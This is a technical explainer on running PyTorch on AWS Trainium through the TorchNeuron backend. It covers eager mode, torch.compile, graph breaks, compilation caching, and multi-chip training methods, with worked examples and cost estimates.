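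Simpson's sample program falls somewhere between these cases. Its one `.to('neuron')` moves the model to Trainium but not the batches of data. PyTorch doesn't normally move tensors between devices automatically, so the program works as written only if the data loader already puts its batches on the chip. Otherwise the batches and their labels need a `.to('neuron')` too. A script that keeps the device in a variable avoids this problem, because changing that variable moves both the model and the data.

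All these counts are for eager mode. If the script also compiles its model with `torch.compile`, it needs another line, even in the version written for `torch.accelerator`, because PyTorch's default compiler backend doesn't support Trainium:

```python
torch.compiler.set_default_backend("neuron")    # 1 added line
model.compile()
```

The developer can instead name the backend in the call, with `torch.compile(model, backend="neuron")`. 박 adds that compiled models currently require `dynamic=False`, which tells PyTorch to compile for fixed tensor shapes. Simpson's compiled example doesn't include it.

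The new line also makes the script specific to Trainium again, so a team that wants to keep one script for both chips has to put it behind a condition:

```python
if device.type == "neuron":
    torch.compiler.set_default_backend("neuron")
```

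## Running operations one at a time in eager mode

A script that never calls `torch.compile` runs in eager mode. PyTorch made this mode the default because it is easier to use and suits machine-learning researchers better. On Trainium, each operation has to go through a compiler before it first runs, unlike most operations on an Nvidia GPU.

### The life of one operation

These three lines are typical of one layer in a model:

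```python
h = x @ w            # multiply by the weights
a = h + b            # add a second set of weights, the bias
r = torch.relu(a)    # replace negative numbers with zero
```

When Python reaches the first line, the dispatcher passes the multiplication to TorchNeuron, which translates it into StableHLO. If TorchNeuron has no NEFF file for this operation at these shapes, the Neuron compiler makes one. TorchNeuron then adds the operation to a queue for the chip and returns control to Python, which moves on to the second line without waiting for the chip to finish. By then `h` has a shape, but the chip may not have computed its numbers yet. The addition can still join the queue because the chip won't start it until the multiplication has finished.

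The addition and `relu` are handled the same way, so the three lines need three NEFF files. Python issues each operation immediately but the chip may execute it later, so AWS's description of eager operations as executing "immediately" isn't strictly accurate. GPUs also work this way. *Eager Mode*, an online introduction to the subject, explains that the CPU schedules the next operation without waiting for the accelerator to finish the last one. PyTorch/XLA also let Python run ahead, but the chip stayed idle in the meantime, whereas in eager mode it can start as soon as the first operation enters the queue.

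The main difference from a GPU is that Nvidia's and PyTorch's engineers compiled most GPU kernels before the user installed them. *PyTorch + CUDA vs. XLA + TPU* (2026) describes the dispatcher calling CUDA kernels and libraries directly, with no compilation step. A typical GPU kernel takes tensor sizes as arguments, so one kernel can handle sentences of any length, while a NEFF file works only for the shapes it was compiled for.

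In return, the Neuron compiler can optimize each program for its exact case. For example, if the part of a tensor that a program will cut out is known in advance, the compiler can replace general-purpose instructions with a direct copy from one part of memory to another. According to AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Graph Compiler* (2026), a group of such changes made affected models run up to five times faster.

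### A compilation for every new shape

Suppose a model uses 40 operators whose input shapes change with the length of the text, and the training data contains texts of 50 different lengths. If each compilation takes 2 seconds and they run one after another, compiling every combination takes 40 × 50 × 2 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. Extra layers with the same shapes as existing ones don't add to this time, because they can reuse the same NEFF files.

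The usual remedy is padding, which means adding filler to each text until it reaches one of a few standard lengths. The program also has to mark the filler so that the model ignores it. With four standard lengths, compilation takes 40 × 4 × 2 = 320 seconds. But the chip has to process the filler too, at every step. The table assumes that the texts are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 500 words long, that every length is equally common, and that the standard lengths are evenly spaced:

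| Standard lengths | Compilation on first use | Average length processed | Extra words processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no padding) | 4,000 seconds | 255 words | none |
| 10 | 800 seconds | 275 words | 8% |
| 4 | 320 seconds | 315 words | 24% |
| 1 | 80 seconds | 500 words | 96% |

The best choice depends on how long the program will run. Suppose a training step takes 0.2 seconds without padding, and its time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Four standard lengths save 3,680 seconds of compilation but add about 0.047 seconds to each step, so the added time cancels the saving after about 78,000 steps. A few lengths are enough for a quick experiment, but a run of several days would do better with ten, or with no padding. TorchNeuron also keeps its compiled files on disk, so a second run with the same shapes can skip compiling them.

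Hugging Face, the company behind several widely used PyTorch libraries, and AWS strongly recommend padding for models that use `torch.compile`, according to *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개*. They also recommend a static key-value cache. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time and stores intermediate results for the text so far in this cache. If the cache grows with each piece, the shapes of the operations that read it grow too, and eager mode also has to compile them for each new shape. If 10 such operators each took 2 seconds to compile per shape, the first answer of 500 pieces would need 10,000 seconds of compilation, nearly three hours. A static cache has its full size from the start, so the shapes stay the same.

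Eager mode reduces the time spent recompiling when a single tensor changes shape. If a program appends each loss to a growing tensor, only the append operation has a new shape, so 100 steps cause about 100 small compilations instead of 100 large ones. At 2 seconds each, these still waste more than three minutes. Keeping the losses in an ordinary Python list avoids these compilations.

### The overhead of each call

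Compilation adds time on first use, but every call also has a fixed overhead. Python runs the line, the dispatcher finds the right function, and autograd may save a record for the backward pass. TorchNeuron then finds the NEFF file and queues the operation. These steps take about as long for a tiny tensor as for a huge one.

On GPUs, the overhead is often 10 to 30 microseconds (millionths of a second) per operation, even though the kernel itself may run for only 5 microseconds, according to *JIT Compilation*, a blogger's guide to compiling models. If the overhead on Trainium were 20 microseconds (again an invented figure), a training step with 2,000 calls would have 2,000 × 20 microseconds, or 40 milliseconds, of overhead, assuming none of it overlapped with other work.

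The queue can hide this overhead, because Python prepares later operations while the chip runs earlier ones. If the average operation keeps the chip busy for 100 microseconds, the chip has 200 milliseconds of work per step. Python needs only 40 milliseconds to issue all the operations, so the step takes about 200 milliseconds and the overhead hardly matters. But if the average operation takes 5 microseconds, the chip has just 10 milliseconds of work. The step still takes about 40 milliseconds, because Python needs that long to issue the operations, so the chip sits idle for three quarters of the step and a faster chip wouldn't help.

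Small operations are common when a model is small, processes only a few examples at once, or does a lot of simple arithmetic such as additions. PyTorch's *Micro-optimizations for the most micro of benchmarks* gives the extreme example of a compiled function that adds 1 to a single number, where nearly all the time goes on overhead. The post warned that fixed overheads would matter more for eager backends that compile many graphs of one operation each. The warning was about backends built on `torch.compile`. TorchNeuron's eager mode is built differently, but it also runs one small compiled program per operation.

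Developers can look for this problem with PyTorch's standard profiler, `torch.profiler`. Amazon's viewer, Neuron Explorer, shows the recorded PyTorch calls alongside the chip's activity, so idle gaps between operations should be visible. Timings should leave out the first few steps, which may include compilation.

### Adaptive Eager Execution

Issuing operations separately also prevents fusion, which combines several operations into one, as Lopes pointed out in a paper on Torchy, an earlier compiler for PyTorch. Suppose `h` in the three-line example is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers, which takes up about 34 megabytes. Without fusion, the chip writes `h` to its main memory, reads it back for the addition, writes `a`, and reads that back for `relu`. These four transfers move about 134 megabytes. A fused version can keep each piece of the calculation close to the arithmetic circuits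 and write only `r` to main memory, unless the program needs `h` or `a` later.

Adaptive Eager Execution is an optional TorchNeuron feature that adds fusion to eager mode without changing the developer's code. When Python runs ahead of the chip, operations wait in the queue. TorchNeuron finds sequences of these operations that it can fuse and runs each sequence as a single operator call.

Fusion reduces the overhead but can't remove it, because Python still issues every operation separately. Suppose Python and the dispatcher take 8 of the hypothetical 20 microseconds, and handing the operation to the chip takes the other 12. If fusion turns 2,000 operations into 500, the overhead falls from 40 milliseconds to 2,000 × 8 + 500 × 12 = 22,000 microseconds, or 22 milliseconds. The analysis also takes some time.

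It isn't clear how much the feature helps programs made of very small operations. These programs would benefit most from fusion, but the chip may run operations as fast as Python queues them, leaving nothing to fuse. TorchNeuron could hold operations back until a sequence builds up, but this would add a delay. AWS doesn't specify in its description of the feature whether TorchNeuron does this.

TorchNeuron must keep operations in their original order because PyTorch programs can change a tensor in place. If `x` is 3, running `y = x * 2` and then `x.add_(1)` leaves `y` at 6 and `x` at 4. In the opposite order, `y` would be 8. A fused call therefore runs its operations in the order the program issued them.

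Fusion can change results slightly because it can change the precision of intermediate values. AWS recommends bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, as the baseline for training. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Suppose one entry of `h` comes out as 257 and the program adds a bias of 1. Without fusion, the chip rounds 257 to 256 when it stores `h`, then adds 1 and rounds the result back to 256. If a fused version keeps the intermediate value in 32 bits, it computes 257 + 1 = 258 and stores that exactly.

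The fused answer is more accurate here, but a test for identical results would fail. AWS also describes the feature as "maintaining functional accuracy". Since AWS warns of small numerical differences, this presumably means that a model works as well with the feature as without it.

If a developer puts `print(h)` after the first line, Python needs the actual numbers in `h`, so it has to wait for the chip to finish the multiplication and for TorchNeuron to copy `h` to the server's ordinary memory. TorchNeuron therefore can't fuse the multiplication with later operations.

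This can make numerical problems confusing to debug. In the bfloat16 example, adding the `print` would change the final answer from 258 to 256, because the chip would have to store `h` in 16 bits again. Someone investigating a small discrepancy could make it disappear by printing the tensor. Turning the feature off while debugging is safer.

Printing the loss once per step barely slows training if the operations are large, since the chip can start again as soon as the next one arrives. Printing a tensor inside every layer slows training much more, because Python repeatedly has to wait for the chip to catch up.

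### Off by default

In the launch post on PyTorch's blog, Bshara, Hundt, Diamant and colleagues promote a "new adaptive eager mode with improved performance". But AWS's documentation for the public beta has the feature off by default. To turn it on, a developer has to set an environment variable before starting the script:

```bash
export TORCH_NEURONX_ENABLE_CONCATENATION=1
```

So anyone who copies the first training loop in the launch post gets eager mode without fusion. AWS doesn't explain this default, but a sensible reason would be caution about numerical differences in a beta. According to the documentation, eager mode with this feature "delivers good performance without compilation overhead". That can only refer to the overhead of compiling whole models, because eager mode still compiles each operator the first time it runs with a new shape.

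A second setting, `TORCH_NEURONX_ENABLE_ASYNC_NRT`, is also off by default. Turning it on makes the Neuron runtime asynchronous so that computation can overlap with communication, as AWS's *Neuron Explorer Environment Variables* explains. The queue that lets Python run ahead is separate and needs no setting. Speed comparisons of eager mode should state how both variables were set.

Amazon Science's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (22 October 2026) also stresses this part of the software. It credits "runtime optimizations" and testing by AI agents with helping PyTorch models run efficiently and reliably on Trainium.

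### When to use eager mode

Eager mode is most useful while a developer is still changing the program. If a model starts producing invalid numbers halfway through training, the developer can set a breakpoint between two layers, print the tensor and check whether the fault is already present. With PyTorch/XLA, the same breakpoint showed placeholders instead of the tensor's values.

Branches that depend on data work normally too. Python waits for the value and then issues only the operations in the branch it takes. The wait adds some time, but there are no separate graphs to compile.

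Researchers benefit most from eager mode. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, argue that Trainium used to suit inference better than research, because models change slowly once a company serves them to users, while researchers constantly try new designs that use a wide range of PyTorch's functions. After a couple of weeks with Trn3 servers, they reported that Trainium now runs PyTorch "the way PyTorch users expect, in eager mode", though they ran into a couple of bugs.

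Eager mode is a poor choice when tensor shapes keep changing and the program can't pad them, or when a model consists of thousands of small operations. It is also wasteful in long training runs and in services that run continuously, because every step repeats the overhead. AWS recommends `torch.compile` for production work and large models, where many repetitions make up for the longer compilation. A developer can combine the two by compiling only the slowest part of a model and leaving the rest in eager mode.

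## Compiling whole models with torch.compile

In eager mode, TorchNeuron makes a separate NEFF file for each operation, whereas `torch.compile` puts as many operations as it can into one file so that the Neuron compiler can optimize them together. But the developer waits longer for the first result and has to write code that PyTorch can capture.

### From Python code to two NEFF files

This program compiles a one-layer network with the same three operations as the eager example:

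```python
import torch

def layer(x, w, b):
    h = x @ w
    a = h + b
    return torch.relu(a)

x = torch.tensor([[1., 2.], [3., 4.]], device="neuron")
w = torch.tensor([[5., 6.], [7., 8.]], device="neuron", requires_grad=True)
b = torch.tensor([-20., 0.], device="neuron", requires_grad=True)

fast_layer = torch.compile(layer, backend="neuron", dynamic=False)
r = fast_layer(x, w, b)       # [[0., 22.], [23., 50.]]
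r.sum().backward()
```

The multiplication gives [[19, 22], [43, 50]], as before. The bias lowers the top-left entry to −1, and `relu` replaces it with 0.

The line with `torch.compile` only wraps the function. Compilation starts when the program first calls `fast_layer` with real tensors, as *Day 2*, a tutorial on PyTorch's compiler, explains (guan404ming, 2026). AWS's guide to TorchNeuron lists four stages of compilation on Trainium.

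TorchDynamo, the part of PyTorch that captures the code, takes in the function's bytecode. Bytecode is the list of simple instructions into which Python translates a program before running it. The line `h = x @ w` becomes roughly "load x, load w, multiply, store the result as h". TorchDynamo steps in just before Python runs the function, works through the instructions and records the tensor operations. The result is an FX graph, PyTorch's standard format for such a record:

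```
inputs: x, w, b
h = matmul(x, w)
a = add(h, b)
r = relu(a)
output: r
```

TorchDynamo also produces guards, which are the conditions under which this graph is valid. One guard here is that `x` has two rows and two columns of 32-bit numbers. PyTorch checks the guards on every later call and reuses the compiled version if they all hold.

AOT Autograd takes in the FX graph and produces two graphs, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass. AOT stands for "ahead of time", because it works out the backward pass before any operation has run. It also rewrites in-place changes as operations that create new tensors, and splits complicated operators into simpler ones, so that the backend has fewer kinds of operator to translate. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to `r`, the backward graph is roughly this:

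```
inputs: G, x, r
m  = G where r > 0, and 0 elsewhere
gw = matmul(transpose(x), m)
gb = column sums of m
output: gw, gb
```

The program's loss is the sum of the entries of `r`, so every entry of G is 1. Then m is [[0, 1], [1, 1]], the gradient for the weights is [[3, 4], [4, 6]] and the gradient for the bias is [1, 2]. The forward graph returns `r` to the program and must also output `x` and `r` for this calculation.

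TorchNeuron's own backend takes in the two FX graphs and translates them into StableHLO, using an importer from the open-source torch-mlir project. The forward graph comes out roughly as follows, with some punctuation removed:

```
h    = dot_general x, w       : tensor<2x2xf32>
bias = broadcast_in_dim b     : tensor<2x2xf32>
a    = add h, bias            : tensor<2x2xf32>
zero = constant 0.0           : tensor<2x2xf32>
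r    = maximum a, zero        : tensor<2x2xf32>
```

StableHLO spells out steps that PyTorch leaves implicit, such as copying the bias to every row. Each line also includes the shape, so a batch of three rows would produce a different program.

The Neuron compiler compiles each StableHLO program into one NEFF file. This network therefore needs two files, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, while eager mode would need at least six for the same operations. A model with a hundred layers also needs only two if TorchDynamo can capture the whole model.

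### Why TorchNeuron bypasses TorchInductor

PyTorch normally passes the graphs from AOT Autograd to TorchInductor, its default code generator. TorchInductor groups the operations into kernels and writes source code for them, using C++ for CPUs and Triton, a GPU kernel language, for GPUs. *Day07：從 torch.compile 看 PyTorch CPU 編譯流程* (jui_ting_chen, 2026) follows a similar small layer along the CPU route, which ends in a compiled C++ library that Python loads and calls.

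Trainium can't run either kind of code without another translation. Much of TorchInductor's work would also be redundant, because the Neuron compiler itself decides which operations to fuse and what order to run them in. AWS doesn't say why it left TorchInductor out, but these are probably the main reasons. PyTorch lets any backend that accepts an FX graph take TorchInductor's place.

The drawback is that Trainium users don't benefit when PyTorch's developers improve TorchInductor. Amazon has to make comparable improvements in its own compiler. Improvements to TorchDynamo and AOT Autograd still reach Trainium users, since TorchNeuron uses both.

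### What the compiler can do with a whole graph

Trainium has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory close to its arithmetic circuits. Because the compiler has the whole graph, it can determine that the backward pass needs `x` and `r` but not `h` or `a`. It can then fuse the three forward operations without writing `h` or `a` to main memory. Adaptive Eager Execution can also fuse operations, but only those waiting in the queue at the time.

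The compiler can also replace a group of operations with a more efficient one. A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Some programs find the rows they need by building a table of zeros and ones and multiplying it by the entire vocabulary table. Since August 2026 the compiler has replaced these steps with a direct copy of the rows, which avoids a temporary table that often takes up about 256 megabytes, according to AWS.

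When several operations use the same data, the compiler can keep it in on-chip memory. In one of Amazon's examples, a Trn3 server now loads a set of 8-bit weights once for a sequence of multiplications, instead of 128 times. In the October release, the compiler began keeping more 8-bit weights and results on the chip, which made one training workload about seven times faster. Both programs suited the change, so other models will gain less.

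Finally, the chip can fetch data for one operation while it computes another. Suppose a model has ten layers, and each takes 3 milliseconds to load its weights and 4 milliseconds to compute (invented figures). Doing these steps one after another takes 10 × (3 + 4) = 70 milliseconds. If the chip loads each layer's weights while it computes the previous layer, only the first load adds time, and the total falls to 3 + 10 × 4 = 43 milliseconds. The compiler can schedule this overlap only if both layers are in the same graph.

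This rearranging can introduce mistakes. The October release fixed more than a dozen compiler bugs, most of which could produce wrong results. In one, the chip could read a value before the transfer supplying it had finished. Developers can check a compiled model by also running a few batches in eager mode and comparing the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

### Graph breaks

TorchDynamo can't capture everything that Python can do. When it reaches code it can't capture, it ends the current graph, leaves that code to ordinary Python and starts a new graph afterwards. This is a graph break. PyTorch lists data-dependent `if` statements, many of Python's built-in functions and functions written in C among the causes. Here is a version of the layer with a data-dependent `if`:

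```python
def layer(x, w, b):
    r = torch.relu(x @ w + b)
    if r.sum() > 100:         # graph break
        r = r / 10
    return r * 2
```

TorchDynamo ends the first graph at the comparison because the sum of `r` doesn't exist until the chip has run that graph. The chip runs it, Python reads the result, and TorchDynamo captures a second graph for whichever branch Python takes. For the inputs above, the sum is 95, so Python skips the division. A test on the shape of `x` wouldn't break the graph, because PyTorch has the shape before the chip computes anything.

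The program still gives the right answer, but more slowly. The chip has to write `r` to main memory and wait for Python at the break, and the compiler can't fuse operations across it. If training uses both branches, it needs three forward and three backward graphs instead of one of each.

The branch that Python skipped stays uncompiled until an input needs it. In a public-facing service, that could happen long after launch, and a user would then have to wait for the compiler. A reply in the forum thread *Does warming up the torch.compile necessarily trigger all cases?* therefore advises developers to warm up a model with inputs that cover every branch.

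`torch.where` removes the break in this example:

```python
def layer(x, w, b):
    r = torch.relu(x @ w + b)
    r = torch.where(r.sum() > 100, r / 10, r)
    return r * 2
```

The chip now computes both possibilities and keeps one, so the choice no longer happens in Python. The extra division takes almost no time. If each branch contained half the model, computing both would be wasteful, and the developer would do better to keep the `if` and compile the branches separately. During training, a division by zero in the unused branch can also put invalid numbers into the gradients.

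By default, `torch.compile` breaks graphs without stopping the program, so a developer may not notice. Setting `fullgraph=True` turns each break into an error:

```python
fast_layer = torch.compile(layer, backend="neuron",
                           fullgraph=True, dynamic=False)
```

The error message includes the line responsible and usually a suggested fix. PyTorch's *Use fullgraph=True to Identify and Eliminate Graph Breaks* (2025) covers several cases, including a function that saves a tensor to disk halfway through its calculation. One fix is to split it into two compiled functions and save the tensor between them. This still produces two graphs, but the developer chooses where to divide them. Another is to skip the save in the compiled version, which produces a single graph but means the tensor isn't saved to disk.

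AWS recommends `fullgraph=True` for the best performance. This setting only checks that TorchDynamo can capture the code, so the Neuron compiler may still reject an operation in the graph. Handwritten NKI kernels can be part of a graph without breaking it.

### What triggers another compilation

TorchNeuron looks up compiled NEFF files on disk by a key calculated from the translated program, the compiler's settings and the compiler's version. Together with the guards, this key determines what happens when something changes:

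| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| New numbers in `x`, `w` or `b` | PyTorch reuses the compiled version |
| Three rows in `x` instead of two | New compilation |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit | New compilation |
| A new value for a Python setting that the function reads | New capture, then a compilation if the translated program differs |
| New compiler options or a new compiler version | New compilation |
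| A restart with nothing changed | TorchNeuron loads the NEFF file from disk |

Training changes the weights at every step, but they are inputs to the graph, so the compiled version remains valid. But upgrading the Neuron SDK brings a new compiler version, which changes every cache key, so a team has to compile all its models again.

By default, when an input's shape changes, PyTorch tries to compile a flexible version that accepts any size. AWS's *NCC_EMOD025* explains that the Neuron compiler rejects such versions because it needs every dimension fixed in advance. Setting `dynamic=False` makes PyTorch compile another fixed-shape version instead. The compiled example in Bshara and colleagues' launch post omits this setting, but it probably works as long as every batch has the same shape.

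Many training programs don't meet that condition. If a data set has 1,000 examples and the program takes 32 at a time, it gets 31 full batches and a last one of 8. The last batch triggers a second compilation of the whole model. Setting `drop_last=True` in PyTorch's data loader leaves out the incomplete batch.

Padding to a few standard lengths works here as it does in eager mode, but PyTorch limits the number of compiled versions of each function. According to PyTorch, the default limit is eight, after which it falls back to eager mode. A program with ten standard lengths would therefore run the last two in eager mode unless the developer raises `torch._dynamo.config.recompile_limit`.

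### Compiling once for a whole cluster

A large training job may run the same program on many servers. If 64 servers each spend 15 minutes waiting for the compiler, the customer pays for 16 hours of server time while the chips do no useful work. Setting `TORCH_NEURONX_NEFF_CACHE_DIR` to a shared network folder lets the servers reuse each other's compiled files. A second cache holds the StableHLO translations, and eager mode uses it too.

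Several processes on one server could still compile the same graph at the same time. According to AWS's *Compilation Cache*, Amazon's plug-in for vLLM coordinates these processes so that the server compiles each graph only once.

Developers can compile a model without a Trainium chip. With `TORCH_NEURONX_COMPILE_ONLY=1`, TorchNeuron produces the NEFF files without running them. On a computer with no Trainium chip, the developer also sets `NEURON_RT_FAKE_INSTANCE_TYPE` to the kind of server that will run the model. A team could compile on a cheap ordinary server and save the files in the shared folder before renting any Trainium chips. Because nothing runs, PyTorch has no computed values to use when choosing a branch. This mode should therefore work best for models without data-dependent graph breaks.

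### How long compilation takes

Most published compile times are for Amazon's older software. In an AWS quickstart for Inferentia, a simple model takes one to two minutes to compile. Hugging Face's *AWS Trainium & Inferentia documentation* gives 30 to 60 minutes for large models, or seconds if the developer can download precompiled files.

AWS reported the improvements in release 2.33 as ratios rather than in minutes. Compile times fell substantially for models made of dissimilar parts, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many subnetworks. In Amazon's internal benchmarks, the backward graph of a large mixture-of-experts model compiled more than 20 times faster. One video-generation model compiled about 80 times faster after Amazon fixed a fault in how the compiler stored the results of an analysis. The chip's runtime also loads large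 NEFF files up to 6.7 times faster.

Some of the other figures describe a single step of compilation. Instruction scheduling became up to 67 times faster on one large graph, but if scheduling took 100 seconds of a 900-second compilation, the total would fall only to about 801 seconds. In the May 2026 release, Amazon cut one phase from 1,586 seconds to 42 on the worst-affected customer's model, yet average compile time across its benchmarks fell by just 1.4%. A more typical figure for 2.33 may be the 12% reduction in total compile time that Amazon measured across its benchmarks from rewriting one analysis.

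### When compilation pays off

Suppose a model takes 900 seconds to compile, and compilation shortens each training step from 1 second to 0.7 seconds. These figures are invented, and they ignore the time that eager mode spends compiling individual operations. The saving is 0.3 seconds a step, so compilation pays for itself after 900 ÷ 0.3 = 3,000 steps:

| Steps | Eager mode | Compiled, including compilation |
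|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 seconds | 1,250 seconds |
| 3,000 | 3,000 seconds | 3,000 seconds |
| 100,000 | 100,000 seconds (27.8 hours) | 70,900 seconds (19.7 hours) |

A researcher who changes the model every 500 steps would lose a net 750 seconds each time. If the program uses three batch shapes that each take 900 seconds to compile, the break-even point rises to 9,000 steps. A later run that loads its compiled files from the cache saves time almost from the first step.

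Faster compilation also makes `torch.compile` worthwhile for shorter runs. If this model compiled 20 times faster, as the mixture-of-experts graph did in Amazon's benchmark, compilation would take 45 seconds and the run would make up that time after 150 steps.

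## Using many chips, and the libraries built on PyTorch

The programs so far ran on a single Trainium chip, but a large language model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Training with Adam, a common method for updating weights, takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. The weight takes 2 bytes in bfloat16, its gradient takes 2, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and the two running averages that Adam keeps take 8 together. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1.12 terabytes.

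A Trainium2 chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, so this model needs at least 12 of them (1,120 ÷ 96 = 11.7). A Trainium3 chip has 144 gigabytes, so the minimum is 8 (1,120 ÷ 144 = 7.8). Either set has 1,152 gigabytes in total, which leaves only 32 to spare. A real run needs more chips because it also has to store activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. TorchNeuron supports activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them later.

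Inference needs much less memory. At 2 bytes per weight, the same model takes 140 gigabytes, so it needs two Trainium2 chips. It would just fit on one Trainium3 chip, but that would leave only 4 gigabytes for users' key-value caches.

Using many chips also shortens training. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each piece of text, so training a model with 70 billion weights on a trillion pieces takes about 4.2 × 10²³ calculations. According to ETCentric's *Amazon Rolls Out New AI Chips, UltraServers and AI Factories* (2025), 144 Trainium3 chips can reach 362 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second each. If they averaged 40% of that speed, a figure assumed here for illustration, one chip would take about 13 years and all 144 would take about 34 days.

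### Five ways to divide the work

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallel (DDP) | The whole model and a share of the examples | Gradients |
| Fully sharded data parallel (FSDP) | A share of the model and a share of the examples | Weights and gradients |
| Tensor parallel | A slice of each large matrix | Partial results within each layer |
| Pipeline parallel | A group of consecutive layers | Outputs and gradients where two groups meet |
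| Expert parallel | Some of a mixture-of-experts model's subnetworks | The data for each piece of text, sent to its experts and back |

DDP is the simplest method, but every chip has to hold all 1.12 terabytes, so DDP alone can't train the 70-billion-weight model. It also has to average 140 gigabytes of gradients at every step, and the usual way of doing this sends about twice that amount through each chip.

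With FSDP on 64 chips, each chip permanently stores only 17.5 gigabytes. Just before running a layer, it collects the rest of that layer's weights from the other chips, which is about 1.75 gigabytes if the model has 80 equal layers. It discards the collected weights after use and collects them again for the backward pass. The chips then combine their gradients, and each keeps only the part that matches its own weights. Each chip transfers about 3 × 140 = 420 gigabytes per step, 1.5 times as much as with DDP. It can hide some of the transfer time by fetching the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer.

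Tensor parallelism divides a single multiplication. In the earlier example, `x` was [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and `w` was [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. One chip could take the first column of `x` and the first row of `w`, and the other chip the rest:

```
chip 0:  [[1], [3]] @ [[5, 6]] = [[ 5,  6], [15, 18]]
chip 1:  [[2], [4]] @ [[7, 8]] = [[14, 16], [28, 32]]
sum:                             [[19, 22], [43, 50]]
```

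The two chips must add their results together to get `y`. Splitting `w` by columns instead gives each chip finished columns of `y`, with nothing to add. Language models usually alternate the two kinds of split, so that the chips need only one exchange for every pair of multiplications. That is still about four exchanges per layer in training, or 320 for a model with 80 layers. For 4,096 pieces of text, each represented by 8,192 16-bit numbers, each exchange combines tables of 67 megabytes. The next operation usually needs the sum, so the chips often have to wait for the exchange to finish.

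Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication, but it can leave chips idle. Suppose four groups of chips hold 20 layers each. If a batch goes through in one piece, only one group works at a time, and each is idle for three quarters of the step. If the batch is split into 12 micro-batches, the first group can start on the next micro-batch while the second group works on the previous one. The forward pass then takes 15 time slots, and each group is idle for 3 of them, or 20% of the time.

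In expert parallelism, the amount of data each chip receives depends on the text, and a popular expert may get several times as much as an unpopular one. In August 2026, AWS added support for exchanges of unequal size to its runtime for Trn2 and Trn3, so the chips don't have to pad every transfer to the same length.

### The links between the chips

A standard Trn2 server has 16 chips. A Trn2 UltraServer uses NeuronLink, Amazon's direct connection between Trainium chips, to join four of these servers into one 64-chip machine. Trn3 UltraServers have up to 144 chips, in two racks.

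| | Trn2 UltraServer | Largest Trn3 UltraServer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 64 | 144 |
| Memory per chip | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| Total memory | 6.1 TB | 20.7 TB |
| NeuronLink bandwidth per chip | 1.28 TB/s | 2.56 TB/s |
| Largest model at 16 bytes per weight, before activations | 384 billion weights | 1.3 trillion weights |

At Trainium2's full NeuronLink rate, the 420 gigabytes of FSDP traffic would take about a third of a second per step. Data moving between UltraServers has to go through Amazon's network adapter, EFA, which gives a Trn2 server 3.2 terabits per second. That is 25 gigabytes per second for each of its 16 chips, about a fiftieth of the NeuronLink rate.

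This gap largely determines which method to use where. Tensor parallelism makes sense only over the fastest links, because it requires many exchanges that the chips must wait for. Hybrid sharded data parallel (HSDP), which TorchNeuron also supports, uses FSDP inside each group of chips and ordinary data parallelism between groups. The weights then travel only over the fast links, and gradients cross the slower network. PyTorch's *Pipeline Parallelism* recommends pipelines for "bandwidth-limited clusters", where computation takes too little time to hide FSDP's transfers.

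### From torch.distributed to NeuronCores

`torch.distributed` is the part of PyTorch that moves data between the workers in a job. DDP, FSDP and PyTorch's tools for tensor and pipeline parallelism use it. TorchNeuron implements the `torch.distributed` communication operations for Trainium, so these tools work on the `neuron` device.

A worker on a GPU server normally controls one whole GPU, but a worker on Trainium controls a NeuronCore, which is only part of a chip. Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips have eight physical cores each, and the Neuron software can join them in pairs that each act as one logical core. With the cores paired, a 16-chip Trn2 server has 64 workers with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

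PyTorch arranges the workers in a grid called a device mesh. This script uses tensor parallelism in one direction and FSDP in the other:

```python
import os, torch
import torch.distributed as dist
from torch.distributed.device_mesh import init_device_mesh
from torch.distributed.fsdp import fully_shard
from torch.distributed.tensor.parallel import parallelize_module

device = torch.accelerator.current_accelerator()
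torch.accelerator.set_device_index(int(os.environ["LOCAL_RANK"]))
dist.init_process_group(dist.get_default_backend_for_device(device))

mesh = init_device_mesh(device.type, (8, 8),
                        mesh_dim_names=("data", "tensor"))
model = Net()
for layer in model.layers:
    parallelize_module(layer, mesh["tensor"], plan)
    fully_shard(layer, mesh=mesh["data"])
fully_shard(model, mesh=mesh["data"])
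```

The developer defines `Net` and `plan` elsewhere; `plan` specifies how to slice each matrix. The eight workers in a tensor group process the same examples with different slices of the model, and the eight groups process different examples. Ray's *Get started with 2D Parallelism (Tensor + Data Parallelism) using FSDP2* covers the same combination for GPUs.

The script doesn't specify a make of chip. Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO* also uses `torch.accelerator` and gets the right communication library from PyTorch. Many tutorials don't do this. For example, Machine Learning Mastery's *train your large model on multiple gpus with tensor parallelism* writes `"cuda"` in two places and selects `"nccl"`, Nvidia's communication library, so a developer would have to edit all three to use Trainium.

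Even a script without Nvidia's names can need new settings. The numbers in `(8, 8)` have to multiply to the number of workers, so a server with eight GPUs would need `(1, 8)` or `(2, 4)`, for example. Memory per worker also changes. Two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each can hold the 140 gigabytes of weights for inference, but two paired cores on Trainium2 have only 48 gigabytes between them. This model would need at least six paired cores, and probably eight so that its matrices divide evenly.

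AWS says FSDP needs no configuration changes, but users of tensor parallelism must specify the number of NeuronCores. The size of the other dimension is the total number of workers divided by the tensor-parallel size. For example, an older AWS tutorial used four servers with 32 workers each and a tensor-parallel size of 8, so it divided Adam's data among 4 × 32 ÷ 8 = 16 workers. For pipelines, the user must divide the model into stages and choose a schedule. The user must also configure EFA for transfers between stages, even when every stage is on the same server.

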